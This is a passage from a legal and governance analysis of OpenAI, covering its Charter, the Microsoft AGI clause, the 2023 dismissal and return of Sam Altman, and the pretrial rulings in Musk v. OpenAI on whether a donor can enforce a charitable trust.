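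OpenAI nevertheless presented the promise as a real constraint. When it announced OpenAI LP, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received less or nothing. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post, it listed the clause among the features that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter from April, took the idea further. It argued that if OpenAI thought an American lab had to reach AGI before a Chinese one, it could lend its computing power and staff to another American company instead of competing with it.

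The Charter was a published policy that gave outsiders no legal basis to sue, and the rivals OpenAI might have helped under it had not signed anything. An attorney general could have used it as evidence of what the nonprofit's purpose required, but would still have had to show that continuing to compete violated that purpose.

### The clause that put the mission above profit

The Charter had more legal weight inside OpenAI's for-profit company. Its operating agreement, the contract governing how it was run and what it owed investors, made the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI printed this passage in a large purple box at the start of its investor and employee paperwork, with a warning that the company might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research without owing investors anything.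 In later paperwork, OpenAI advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Other terms supported this clause. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any returns above investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

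The priority clause mainly protected the nonprofit's directors from investors. If OpenAI had withdrawn a profitable model for safety reasons, an investor who sued would have had to argue against an agreement he had signed. The clause was much less useful for forcing OpenAI to act. Investors and employees were parties to the agreement, but if they had sued to make OpenAI help a competitor, winning would have reduced the value of their own stakes.

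The attorneys general could hold the business to the mission indirectly, as Not For Private Gain (2025) explained in a follow-up letter in May. The nonprofit owned the entity that managed the company, so its directors had full control of the business. If the business subverted the mission, the directors had failed in a duty that the attorneys general could enforce. This seems right for a gross breach. But an attorney general would have found the promise to assist a rival much harder to enforce, because a court would probably defer to directors who had honestly considered the matter and decided that the rival was not safe enough.

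### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In November 2023, VentureBeat reported that, according to OpenAI's website, the nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover that system. Microsoft could keep using the earlier models, but the nonprofit would decide what to do with the AGI system. Altman had described this arrangement to Congress in May 2023 as one of OpenAI's safeguards.

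Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so operational, though he saw no legal obstacle. He thought it could lead to a "big dispute" because Microsoft's commercial interests might conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission.

The contract needed a more precise test than the Charter's definition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that the companies agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion. This test depends on the money a system can make, rather than the work it can do, as in the Charter. A system could outperform people at most jobs and still fail the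 test because competition kept its price low.

The profit test weakened the clause's protection for the public, because the nonprofit could keep AGI from Microsoft only once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay the earliest investors everything they were owed. But the test also addressed a reasonable worry. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would declare AGI prematurely in order to escape the contract. Fortune's account and the report of a profit test could both be right if the board made the declaration and the profit figure limited when it could do so.

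In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). A declaration could still end the revenue share and some of Microsoft's other rights, but it would no longer deny Microsoft access to AGI. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

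OpenAI's board never used the clause. OpenAI and Microsoft had created it by agreement and could remove it the same way, even though OpenAI had presented it as a protection for "the rest of humanity".

### The dismissal, day by day

Three directors had left the nonprofit's board earlier in 2023, leaving six by the autumn. Altman, Greg Brockman (chairman and president) and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the three outside directors made up that majority.

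On Friday 17 November, the four directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board, telling him only minutes before they told the public. OpenAI (2023) said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's ability to carry out its responsibilities. The directors gave no example. They invoked the mission and the Charter but did not accuse Altman of violating either. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did several senior researchers.

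On Saturday 18 November, investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, then missed the deadline for a deal.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. That night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati, who had wanted to rehire the two men. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

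On Monday 20 November, employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The Decoder (2023) first reported about 650 signatories and later 730. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Some investors were looking into legal action, and one expected a suit as early as the next day but did not specify what kind. Competitors tried to recruit the staff, and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce offered to match researchers' salaries.

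Over Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November, Altman and the board reached a deal, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair along with the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

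The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. In March 2024 it found that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board with three new directors. Even if that finding was correct, the four directors could have acted within their powers, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when his conduct does not require it. OpenAI did not publish a written report of the investigation, so outsiders cannot judge how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

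### What witnesses later testified

Much of the directors' case became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that the independent directors had asked him for evidence and that he had sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

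The deposition also exposed weaknesses in the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo accused Altman of misrepresenting a company lawyer's opinion on whether a version of GPT-4 had to go through a safety review, but Sutskever had not asked the lawyer about it. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported it. He also called the directors' process "rushed" and attributed this to their inexperience in board matters.

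Sutskever testified at the trial in May 2026 that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The complaint had therefore built up slowly, and the rush was in how the directors acted on it. After the dismissal, he supported Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported.

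Other witnesses supported the general accusation:

- Murati, in testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".
- Toner told the court that the directors had no single cause for the dismissal. They had seen a pattern in his honesty and candour and in his resistance to the board's oversight.
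- McCauley, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit company, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board," California Insider reported, and said he regretted what he called misunderstandings. When Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had accused Altman of lying or misleading them, Altman said he disagreed with them. The lawyer also pressed him on his conditions for returning in 2023, which included replacing the board and vetting a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

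This testimony makes the board's original explanation considerably more credible than it looked in 2023. Four people who had worked closely with Altman gave broadly similar accounts, though not fully independent ones, because Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati. McCauley's evidence also connects the complaint to the mission. Directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot check whether the company is putting safety before profit, whatever the operating agreement requires.

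### Why the dismissal failed

One reading of these events is that legal control gave the board little power against employees and investors. No court overruled the directors, and no investor had the votes to remove them. But Microsoft had offered jobs to the staff and already held a licence to OpenAI's technology. If everyone who signed the letter had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with 23 employees. The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company", but there is no good way to tell how many signed for the mission, for Altman or for the money.

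The other reading is that the directors had adequate powers and used them badly. They had 52 pages of complaints about Altman but explained his dismissal to the public in half a sentence. They told Microsoft, the company that could most easily hire away their staff, only shortly before everyone else. Their first interim chief executive had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but then tried to bring him back. The directors might have kept many of the employees if they had checked their evidence, secured a successor who supported the decision and explained their reasons on the first day.

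But some of these mistakes came from the directors' weak position. They kept the discussions secret because they had reason to think Altman would stop them if he found out. Consulting Microsoft or the senior staff beforehand would have given a veto to the people whose interests the nonprofit was supposed to be able to override.

The board probably lost so quickly and completely because it handled the dismissal badly. But even a well-prepared board would have faced employees who could leave together for Microsoft, which had money, computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and it could have won only by persuading them. The directors did win some concessions, as Altman spent almost four months off the board and had to accept an investigation. D'Angelo kept his seat, and OpenAI's *Our structure* still lists him as a director.

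The directors would face the same difficulty, more severely, if they tried to keep the Charter's promise to assist a rival. They would have to ask employees to give up a race they might win and much of the value of their shares. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that, after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied, in effect, that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her answer is a defensible reading of the Charter, which says that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but thought the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no.

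After the dismissal, OpenAI discussed a merger with Anthropic. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement". The talks did not lead to a merger. They resembled the union with a safety-focused lab that the Charter envisaged, but a leadership crisis had prompted them, without any finding that Anthropic was close to AGI.

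### The new mission statement and the 2026 principles

In its tax returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It shortened this to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" in its 2024 return, which became public in November 2025. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, wrote that OpenAI was prioritizing profits over safety. According to Gioino, he also argued that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if their mission didn't mention it.

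The deletion of "safely" is less dramatic than it sounds. Gioino writes that the word had appeared in every earlier return, but Willison shows that OpenAI added it only for 2022, though earlier versions did refer to "safe AI technology". The shorter wording closely follows the mission in the 2018 Charter and the purpose that Not For Private Gain quotes from the certificate of incorporation as amended in April 2020. The description in the return has some legal significance, because the tax authority can use it to check whether a charity is keeping to its mission, but editing it does not amend the certificate. The removal of the phrase about financial return deserved at least as much attention. That phrase had distinguished OpenAI from an ordinary company, and OpenAI dropped it from the return for the year in which, according to The Fletcher School, investors put in $6.6 billion that would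 become debt unless OpenAI restructured.

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles, a day before it announced the contract changes that ended the AGI clause. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In it, Altman promises to resist the concentration of power, to give people wide access to AI and to work with governments and other companies on new risks. Much of the text concerns products, data centres and the economy. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the statement as a shift from the Charter's focus on the long-term risks of AGI to a focus on its effects on society now.

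Altman leaves out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it, along with the fiduciary duty to humanity, the commitment to minimise conflicts of interest and the definition of AGI. His nearest substitute for the promise is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could mean a joint pause, which the Charter did not mention. But he is predicting collaboration, which would not require OpenAI to give up the lead.

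Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, takes the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Desmarais may well be right about OpenAI's intentions, but Altman does not revoke the promise. He doesn't mention the Charter, even though he commits to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The Charter, including the promise, is still on OpenAI's website, and OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California requires the company to publish it.

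The new principles therefore do not formally replace the Charter, but the Charter has lost much of its legal support. The clause that put the Charter above profit was in the operating agreement of a company that became a PBC in October 2025. The PBC's directors must put the mission first only on questions of safety and security. They could treat helping a rival finish its AGI as such a question if they thought a race was making AGI more dangerous. They could also treat it as a matter of business strategy, and Altman's principles would give them no reason not to.

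## Musk v. OpenAI before trial: can a donor enforce a lab's mission?

The OpenAI Charter gave outsiders no right to sue, so anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to its mission in court needed another basis. Elon Musk had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, and he argued that he gave the money on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. If he was right, his gifts had created a charitable trust, and OpenAI broke its terms by building a closed, profit-seeking business. Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor in Musk's position could sue to enforce such a trust, but she did not decide whether one existed.

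### The money

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the undisputed facts in the summary judgment order in *Musk v. Altman*. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, totaling about $25 million, and another $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. OpenAI reported about $133 million in charitable contributions for those five years, so more than a quarter came from Musk.

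Musk gave all of this money through intermediaries. The first was YC.org, OpenAI's "fiscal sponsor", which could take tax-deductible gifts and pass them on while OpenAI waited for its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets a tax deduction immediately, and the organisation that runs the fund then owns the money. The donor can recommend charities, but the organisation has no legal duty to follow the advice. But neither side in the lawsuit found an occasion when an intermediary failed to pass on Musk's money as he directed.

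Musk and OpenAI never signed a gift agreement, so Musk had to rely on emails, testimony and OpenAI's public documents to show that he had attached conditions to his donations.

### The 2017 emails and Brockman's notes

By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would cost more than donors were likely to give. Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it "as its cash cow". OpenAI's lawyers date this proposal to February 2018.

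On 20 September 2017, during discussions about who would govern OpenAI, Musk told the others to either "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk.

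Musk's email is the closest thing in the court's orders to a written condition, but it came late. OpenAI says he had already stopped his quarterly payments in August. After he left the board in February 2018, he gave just under $10 million more, all of it for rent. The email might have put a condition on the rent money, but hardly on the $25 million he had already given. For that money, he needed to rely on the looser exchanges of 2015 and 2016.

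Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's private notes, which Musk calls a diary. In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman discussed OpenAI's future with Sutskever and recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. He added that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected "a very nasty fight" and thought Musk could correctly say that they had not been honest with him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

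Brockman's notes are damaging but ambiguous. The line about a lie could be an admission, or it could be Brockman deciding not to make a promise he might break. He also wrote of Musk that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and convert it without him. That suggests he was worried about excluding Musk, not necessarily about turning a charity into a company. In January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

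Brockman's notes matter more for Musk's fraud claim than for his trust claim. The fraud claim depends on what Brockman and Altman intended when they reassured Musk. Brockman's private thoughts are only indirect evidence on the trust claim, which depends on what Musk intended and made known when he gave the money.

### What moved to OpenAI LP

OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, its capped-profit subsidiary, on 11 March 2019. It then transferred all of its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed to the for-profit side. An OpenAI representative testified that investors' and employees' returns had to reach a cap "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in what was left.

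A charity may own a business, and OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled its for-profit arm. But if Musk's gifts had to support nonprofit, open-source research, the transfer moved what those gifts had paid for into an entity meant partly to earn returns for investors.

Musk knew part of this at the time. Altman sent him draft terms for the subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. When the press covered the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him the size of the cap or told him that the nonprofit had handed over almost everything it had.

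### Two lawsuits and a refused injunction

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew the suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court in August. By November, the federal suit had 26 claims, and Zilis and Musk's AI company, xAI, had joined him as plaintiffs. Musk also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue on the public's behalf as a relator. The attorney general eventually refused, so Musk had to show he was entitled to sue in his own right.

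Before the attorney general answered, Musk had also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have paused OpenAI's planned conversion until the trial. A plaintiff normally has to show that he will probably win, that he would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that both fairness between the parties and the public interest favour it. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 4 March 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*.

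On the trust claim, the judge called Musk's chance of success "a toss-up". She found his emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had used its founding commitments to seek his money. But apart from the emails, there was no contract or gift document, and OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself.

If there was a trust, she said, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and fairness would favour Musk because Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that it causes "significant and irreparable harm" when the public's money, in the form of tax deductions, pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. But she said Musk had undermined his claim of irreparable harm by leading a $97.4 billion bid for all of OpenAI's assets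 a few weeks earlier.

Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), said Judge Gonzalez Rogers had concluded "that there might well be a charitable trust". That is a fair reading if "might well" means about even odds. She denied the injunction on this claim for lack of evidence, but accepted in a footnote that Musk could sue as the settlor, the person whose gift creates a trust. She offered a quick trial that autumn, but it took place the following spring.

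Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, held in May that the founders' emails did not amount to an express contract, which has to be stated in words. She let Musk pursue a claim for breach of an implied contract, which a court infers from the parties' conduct. He dropped that claim in October, when she required him to choose between it and a claim for unjust enrichment. That left him without a contract to enforce, and the alleged trust became his main way of holding OpenAI to its mission.

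### What a denial of summary judgment means

OpenAI and Microsoft next asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if the important facts are not in genuine dispute and the law favours the party asking. The judge has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side, in this case Musk, and draw every reasonable inference for him. On 15 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers ruled as follows:

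| Claim | Against | What Musk had to prove | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | They diverted property he had given for a specific charitable purpose | Trial |
| Fraud | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | They knowingly misled him to make him rely on them, and he reasonably did so and lost by it | Trial |
| Constructive fraud | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | They breached a duty of trust towards him, and he relied on them and lost by it | Trial |
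| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | They unfairly kept a benefit at his expense | Trial |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty | Microsoft | It knew of the breach and gave substantial help | Trial |
| Unjust enrichment | Microsoft | It unfairly kept a benefit at his expense | Rejected |
| Interference with contract | Microsoft | It deliberately disrupted a valid contract | Rejected |

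"Trial" in this table means only that a reasonable jury could have decided for Musk. Gonzalez Rogers did not find that he had attached conditions to his gifts, that OpenAI had broken any, or that anyone had lied. She decided who may sue herself, because that was mostly a question of law, though an appeals court could have disagreed.

### What turns a gift into a trust

California courts require a charitable trust to have property, a charitable purpose, and a settlor who showed an intention to create it, though the settlor need not use the word "trust". Gonzalez Rogers took this three-part test from *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve*, a 1999 case about land that a donor had given to a city for a desert wildlife preserve.

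Someone who breaks the condition of a conditional gift can lose the property to the donor or another recipient, but nobody can order them to do what the donor wanted. If the gift creates a trust instead, the trustee has a duty that a court can enforce. When a document is ambiguous, California courts usually prefer to find a trust, partly because forfeiture is harsh and partly because most donors care more about the purpose than about getting the property back. This preference helped Musk, who had said that he kept no right to have his money returned, but it could not help him show that he had imposed any terms at all.

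The property requirement also limits what a donor can claim. Musk said he had contributed his time, expertise, reputation and contacts as well as money. OpenAI (2025) replied in its motion for summary judgment that a trust can hold property but not labour or know-how. It also addressed some Teslas he had given, which went as bonuses to four employees he named. Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on these points. They would have mattered if Musk had won, because $38 million is a tiny fraction of OpenAI's value by 2026. To claim much more, he would presumably have had to trace his money into the technology it paid for and then into OpenAI LP.

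### Whether a donor can sue

Whether donors can enforce a charity's purpose matters because attorneys general do not always do so. *Holt*, the 1964 case that let minority trustees sue, is the main California authority for letting people other than the attorney general enforce that purpose. The attorney general had declined to act because he saw no harm to the public interest. Justice Traynor, writing the opinion, called that test "clearly incorrect". A charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, not for some other good purpose. By this standard, OpenAI could not answer Musk simply by showing that ChatGPT benefits the public.

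*Holt* is less clear about donors. Traynor wrote that donors who direct their gifts to particular purposes have their own interest, but he did not have to decide whether a donor could sue, because the plaintiffs were trustees. He also quoted an older rule that only a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with "some reversionary interest in the trust property" may object to its use. Musk could rely on the first passage and OpenAI on the second.

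The closest precedent for Musk was *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel 2005). A foundation gave $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA's medical school and specified the qualifications its holder needed. It later sued, alleging that the university had appointed an unqualified person. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The appeals court disagreed. It first concluded that the agreement was a conditional contract, not a trust, then added that the donor could have sued "in this type of case" even if it were a trust.

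Unlike Musk, the foundation also had a signed agreement. It detailed UCLA's obligations, required yearly reports, and would move the money to another University of California medical school if UCLA broke the terms. OpenAI argued that the foundation could sue because of this transfer clause. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the money would have gone to another school, not back to the foundation, so the foundation had no more of a reversionary interest than Musk did. She was right about the clause, but a signed agreement is still much better evidence of a donor's conditions than friendly emails.

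The two sides also disagreed about the Restatements of Trusts, which summarise the law made by courts. They are written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not a statute, but courts often adopt its rules. The Second Restatement, from 1959, said that a person with a "special interest" could sue to enforce a charitable trust, but that the settlor, the person who created the trust, could not sue merely for being the settlor. The Third Restatement, in a part published in 2012, added the settlor to those who can sue. Its commentary explains that this respects donors' reasonable expectations and improves enforcement.

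OpenAI objected that no California court had adopted the new rule for settlors, and that a federal court applying state law must follow existing law, not predict how it will change. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts had treated the Third Restatement as an update of the Second, and that nothing required them to adopt it clause by clause. She relied particularly on a 2022 decision about Narcotics Anonymous. That decision gives Musk only limited support. According to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson, the plaintiff was not the settlor and lost for lack of standing, partly because the rule on special interests covers only irrevocable trusts. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 California appeals decision that OpenAI quoted for the statement that it was "well established" that a settlor with no reversionary interest cannot sue.

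On the Californian precedents alone, OpenAI's position was probably stronger than the judge's order suggests, but the policy argument favours Musk. His gifts were large, he had helped to found the charity, and the attorney general had declined to let him sue for the public, so a donor's claim was the only one available to him. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article, describes *L.B. Research* as apparently the start of a move towards letting donors sue in California. It also explains that the state had been reluctant because, if every donor could sue, a charity might have to defend its decisions against anyone who had once given it a small sum.

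Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk also qualified under California's statutory list of people who can sue over a charitable trust, because of his special interest in the trust and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest". OpenAI had argued that the list covers only nonprofits incorporated in California, and that no court had ever applied it to one from another state. She answered that OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California. This part of the ruling could affect other AI labs, since a Delaware nonprofit that works in California may face more potential plaintiffs than its founders expected.

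### The donor-advised funds

OpenAI next argued that Musk was not the donor. He had given his money to Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, taken the tax benefits and accepted in writing that he no longer controlled the money. Those organisations then made the gifts to OpenAI, so OpenAI said that they were the settlors, if anyone was.

OpenAI relied mostly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a federal appeals court held that a donor could not sue his donor-advised fund over excessive fees. Gonzalez Rogers saw several differences. Philip Pinkert objected to how the fund managed the money, while Musk objected to what the final recipient did with it. Pinkert had kept no right to advise on fees, but Musk had kept and used the right to recommend OpenAI. The trial judge in *Pinkert* had also distinguished Pinkert's claim from a donor's suit to enforce a restricted gift. Gonzalez Rogers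 added that a contrary ruling would greatly weaken enforcement for a large share of charitable trusts.

Her reasoning is persuasive on whether Musk had enough at stake to sue, but it leaves a harder question about the trust itself, which is how his conditions attached to the money OpenAI received. Under his own agreements, his contributions to the funds were unconditional. OpenAI argued that he had no power to make the funds impose restrictions, and that there was no evidence they or YC.org had done so. Musk's best answer was probably that he had settled the terms directly with Altman and the others, who knew the money was his. A jury might well have accepted that, but a donor who wants enforceable terms would be unwise to rely on it.

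### A general gift or a specific one

OpenAI's strongest argument against the existence of a trust was that Musk had only supported a charity whose mission he liked. Under the Third Restatement, a gift for a charity's general purposes is charitable but does not create a trust, while a gift for a specific purpose does. For example, a $1 million gift to a hospital with no instructions is an ordinary donation, but if the donor gives it "to support medical research", that creates a trust and the hospital may not spend the money on a car park.

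Musk said the specific purpose was research by an organisation that stayed nonprofit and open source. OpenAI replied that his lawyers had only repeated its own public commitments, including its certificate of incorporation, which promised open source only "when applicable". Every gift to a charity is subject to the charity's stated purposes. If that made a gift specific, the exception for general gifts would disappear, and any donor could claim to be a settlor. OpenAI also pointed out that its tax returns and audited accounts reported no restricted donations of this kind, and that Musk had access to these records and did not object.

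Gonzalez Rogers rejected the idea that a donor's condition must go beyond the charity's mission. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust, even though such research is already a large part of what the hospital does. Similarly, a donor could require a nonprofit, open-source organisation to remain nonprofit and open-source. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had done so, because he had testified that he had and there was some evidence on both sides. She did not rule on his further argument that founders should get more favourable treatment than ordinary donors, which she called "novel, and unsupported".

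Her comparison works up to a point. The hospital's donor has singled out one activity among several, which makes the gift specific. Musk's alleged conditions covered the whole organisation, including its legal form and its policy on releasing technology, and would have bound OpenAI long after it spent his money. A court could enforce such terms, but it would want clear evidence that both sides had understood them as conditions of the gift. The emails are good evidence that the founders shared an ideal, but weaker evidence that Musk made his money depend on it, especially since he later suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla.

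OpenAI could win this argument while accepting that it had legal duties. Its own motion cited a California decision that all the assets of a charitable corporation are subject to a charitable trust whose terms are the corporation's stated purposes. The attorney general could enforce those purposes whether or not Musk's gifts were specific. If the gifts were only general, the mission would still bind OpenAI, but Musk could not sue to enforce it.

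### Microsoft's part

Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach a fiduciary duty to him. Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and had received licences to its technology. Under California law, a defendant is liable for aiding and abetting such a breach only if it knew of the specific breach and gave substantial help or encouragement. A vague suspicion of wrongdoing is not enough, though a jury can infer knowledge from circumstances. Microsoft's motion focused on the knowledge requirement.

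The best evidence against Microsoft was an email from its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Altman had told Microsoft in March 2018 about plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew, and wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". According to notes of an October 2020 meeting, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company needed to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". In 2022 Altman told Microsoft about a planned restructuring, partly meant to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk".

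Microsoft answered that no witness had testified that anyone told it of duties to Musk. OpenAI had also confirmed in each of their main agreements that the deal would not breach an obligation to anyone else. Gonzalez Rogers thought this contradicted Musk's evidence but did not negate it, and left the question to the jury. Scott's email probably shows less than Musk needed, because Scott was guessing what donors believed, and a disappointed donor does not necessarily have a legal right. But it does show that a senior Microsoft executive saw the conflict a year before OpenAI LP existed.

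She had already dismissed a claim that Microsoft aided the alleged fraud, because its involvement began in July 2019, after the last of the alleged false promises. She now rejected the claim that Microsoft had been unjustly enriched at Musk's expense, since it had received nothing directly from him. The surviving claim, that Microsoft helped breach a trust or other duty to Musk, could succeed only if his claim against OpenAI established that duty and its breach. Had Musk proved both claims, Microsoft would have been liable as well as OpenAI. An investor that knows about a charity's commitments could therefore be liable for financing their breach, even if the charity states in their contract that it is breaching none.

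### Reliance and the deadline

OpenAI also argued against the fraud claim that being "enthusiastic" about the nonprofit in September 2017 expressed a feeling, not a promise, and that Musk had not believed it anyway. Musk had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled". Gonzalez Rogers held that a promise made with no intention of keeping it can be fraud, and that a jury could read Brockman's notes as evidence that this intention was missing. On reliance, a person can have suspicions but still accept a reassurance and keep paying, as Musk had done with the rent.

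That testimony created a second problem for Musk. A fraud suit must be filed within three years of when the victim discovered, or should have discovered, the facts, so he could not sue in August 2024 over something he should have discovered before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to his suspicions in 2017, the draft terms in 2018 and the public announcements in 2019. Musk said OpenAI had changed gradually and he understood the full extent only in 2023, after Microsoft's $10 billion investment. He cited Altman's March 2019 message, which had assured him that investors "should never expect a profit".

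To prove the trust claim, Musk wanted to show that he had cared about the nonprofit structure from the start and watched it closely. But that close attention made it harder to explain why he had waited until 2024 to sue. Gonzalez Rogers left the question of when Musk had discovered the alleged breach for the trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the trial would begin in late April. Musk lost at trial because he had sued too late.

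## The 2026 trial of Musk v. OpenAI: a claim brought too late

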